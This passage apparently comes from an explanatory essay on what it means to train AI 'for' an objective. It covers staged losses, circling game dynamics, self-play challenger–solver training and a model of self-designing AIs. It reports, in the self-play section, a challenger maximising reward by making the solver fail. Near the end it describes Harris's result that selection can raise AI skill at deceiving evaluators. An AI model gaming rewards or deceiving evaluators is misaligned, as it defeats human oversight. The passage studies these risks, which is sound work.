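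Ten steps instead of five would have taken θ to −0.79. Using the losses in the opposite order, with five steps, would have left it at +0.34, and training on both at once with equal weights would have led to 0. The result therefore depends on the order and length of the stages as well as on the losses. Someone could afterwards find a weighted sum that is lowest at −0.34, with about a third of the weight on the first loss, but they would be inventing an objective to fit the outcome, as with the bottle cap.

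*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) describes a method that is guaranteed to approach a Pareto-critical point, where no small change improves every objective at once. In the example, every value of θ from −1 to 1 is such a point, because moving either way raises one of the losses. Pareto criticality therefore rules out some values of θ but doesn't determine which of the remaining values to choose.

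A penalty for drift makes the length of training less important. If the second loss were (θ + 1)² + 0.5(θ − 1)², θ would settle at −0.33 however long training continued. In real training, the penalty is for moving away from whatever the earlier stage produced, including its mistakes, and not for increasing the earlier loss.

The example exaggerates the conflict by giving the model only one parameter. A network with billions of parameters can often learn to behave differently in different contexts. Still, the example shows why calling a finished chatbot "optimized for" something is less precise than it sounds.

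### Programs that train one another

In pretraining the text stays the same whatever the model does, but in reinforcement learning the model learns from answers it produces, so changes to the model also change its data. There is still a single objective if the questions and the scoring rule are fixed, because each setting of the parameters then has a definite average reward. The model can miss a good answer because it never happens to produce it, but that answer would get the same score whenever it appeared.

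Trouble starts when the score depends on another program that is also learning. Suppose one player controls x and has the loss xy, while another controls y and has the loss −xy. Gradient descent moves x at a rate of −y and y at a rate of x. If they start at x = 1 and y = 0, they pass through (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) and return to where they began. With extremely small steps they circle forever. No function of x and y can fall throughout, because it would have to be lower at the end of a circuit than at the start, and these are the same point. (With steps of 0.1 they spiral outwards, ending each circuit about 37 per cent further from the centre.)

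Adding the two losses doesn't help, because xy − xy is zero everywhere. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for language models trained with GRPO. In a symmetric zero-sum game, if the same answer supplies both players' moves and training scores both roles in one group, the rewards cancel exactly and the model learns nothing about strategy. Using separate copies of the model avoids this, but then each copy has its own objective.

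In 2018 David Balduzzi and colleagues showed how to separate the interactions in such games into a part that behaves like descent on a shared function and a part that circles. In 2019 Balduzzi and others studied self-play, in which a program trains against versions of itself. When strategies beat one another in a cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors, beating the latest opponent does not necessarily make a program stronger overall, so they proposed training a varied population of players. *DiffFP* (2025) still lists persistent cycles among the reasons that self-play may fail to reach a Nash equilibrium. Gao's comparison with evolution works best for this kind of training.

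Developers now use self-play to generate problems for language models. In R-Zero, a challenger and a solver start from the same model and train each other without human-written tasks. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the central finding from systems like this concerns their stability. To see why, suppose a challenger earns most for questions that the solver gets right half the time. If it asks questions of difficulty 6 when the solver's halfway mark is 5, its gradient favours easier questions. But if the solver meanwhile improves until its halfway mark is 7, the challenger has moved in the wrong direction.

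*DARC* (2026) proves that such reversals can happen in a simple model. It also reproduces R-Zero and compares solvers and questions from different rounds. If the questions had become steadily harder and the solvers steadily better, accuracy would have changed smoothly across the rounds, but it rose and fell. This is good evidence that the two programs were not improving on a common scale, although erratic accuracy doesn't prove that they were going in circles.

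The challenger may also gain by making the solver fail. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a scheme for training coding agents in which a challenger could maximize its own reward at the solver's expense, for example by making success depend on a pseudo-random function of the solver's code. Its authors therefore do not want self-play to explore the rules of the game fully.

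*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) has one network act as both the challenger, which writes questions, and the solver, which answers them. It adds the solver's loss to the challenger's loss multiplied by a weight, so each update uses a single number. But that number is calculated from questions and answers the network generates, and the network changes as it trains.

Self-play can still be useful. Some games have a scale on which players can keep improving, and storing old versions can help where there is a cycle. The circling players never reach the equilibrium at (0, 0), but their average position over a full circuit is exactly that point. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026), which treats alignment as a game between models, uses stored versions to obtain a guarantee over a finite time. It also notes that there is no general proof that this kind of self-play converges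 to an equilibrium with more than two players.

### AIs that design their successors

Even a fixed objective may fail to control what happens if AI systems design later ones. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a branching tree of programs, each of which proposes successors. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that humans allocate to its successors. Humans set the allocation rule but don't control what the programs propose.

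Fitness can fall in this model, even towards zero. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but its successors all have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its successors have a fitness of 2. After three generations, A's line has grown to 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 and B's to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Harris shows that a line's long-run success depends on its lineage exponent, which is the geometric mean over time of its members' average fitness. The exponent is 1 for A's line and 2 for B's, so B's line takes over even though A had the higher fitness.

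Harris then adds a safeguard called η-locking, which gives every program at least a small fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy that only ever copies itself. If a tenth of A's successors are locked copies with a fitness of 3, A's line overtakes B's in the sixth generation. Harris proves that with this safeguard and an upper limit on fitness, the population's mean fitness converges to the highest value that any line of programs can reach or approach. Without an upper limit, large numbers of low-fitness programs can keep reappearing.

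Maximizing an objective is good only if humans have chosen the right one. Harris supposes that an AI's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its success in deceiving human evaluators, and that the two evolve independently. Fitness is then highest when both are highest, so selection increases deception along with capability. Harris suggests that objective tests could remove this pressure, though programs might still exploit faults in the tests.

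The model leaves out communication and strategic interaction between AIs, and in the model a program's fitness doesn't depend on which other programs exist. This excludes most of what makes biological fitness unstable. Even with these simplifications, a single objective guarantees progress only with further assumptions about inheritance.

### What a written loss leaves open

Despite these complications, developers have a kind of control that is absent in natural selection. They write the loss before training and can later use it to compare old and new models, so it provides the sort of fixed standard that Price wanted for biology. They can also change it when they dislike the result. *Never Stop Thinking* describes developers who changed their reward to account for an unwanted behaviour, retrained the model and released that version. A breeder can do something similar, as Muir did with the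 hens, but nobody could revise what selection favoured in human ancestors.

But a loss measures only what a model does on the training examples. In the mazes where every door was red, a model got the same score whether it headed for doors or for red things. Which of the two it learns depends on the network's structure, its starting parameters and how the training algorithm adjusts them.

Once developers know which cases matter, they can often add examples that distinguish such rules, but they can't test every situation in advance. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. Writing down the objective makes these failures easier to recognize but doesn't prevent them.
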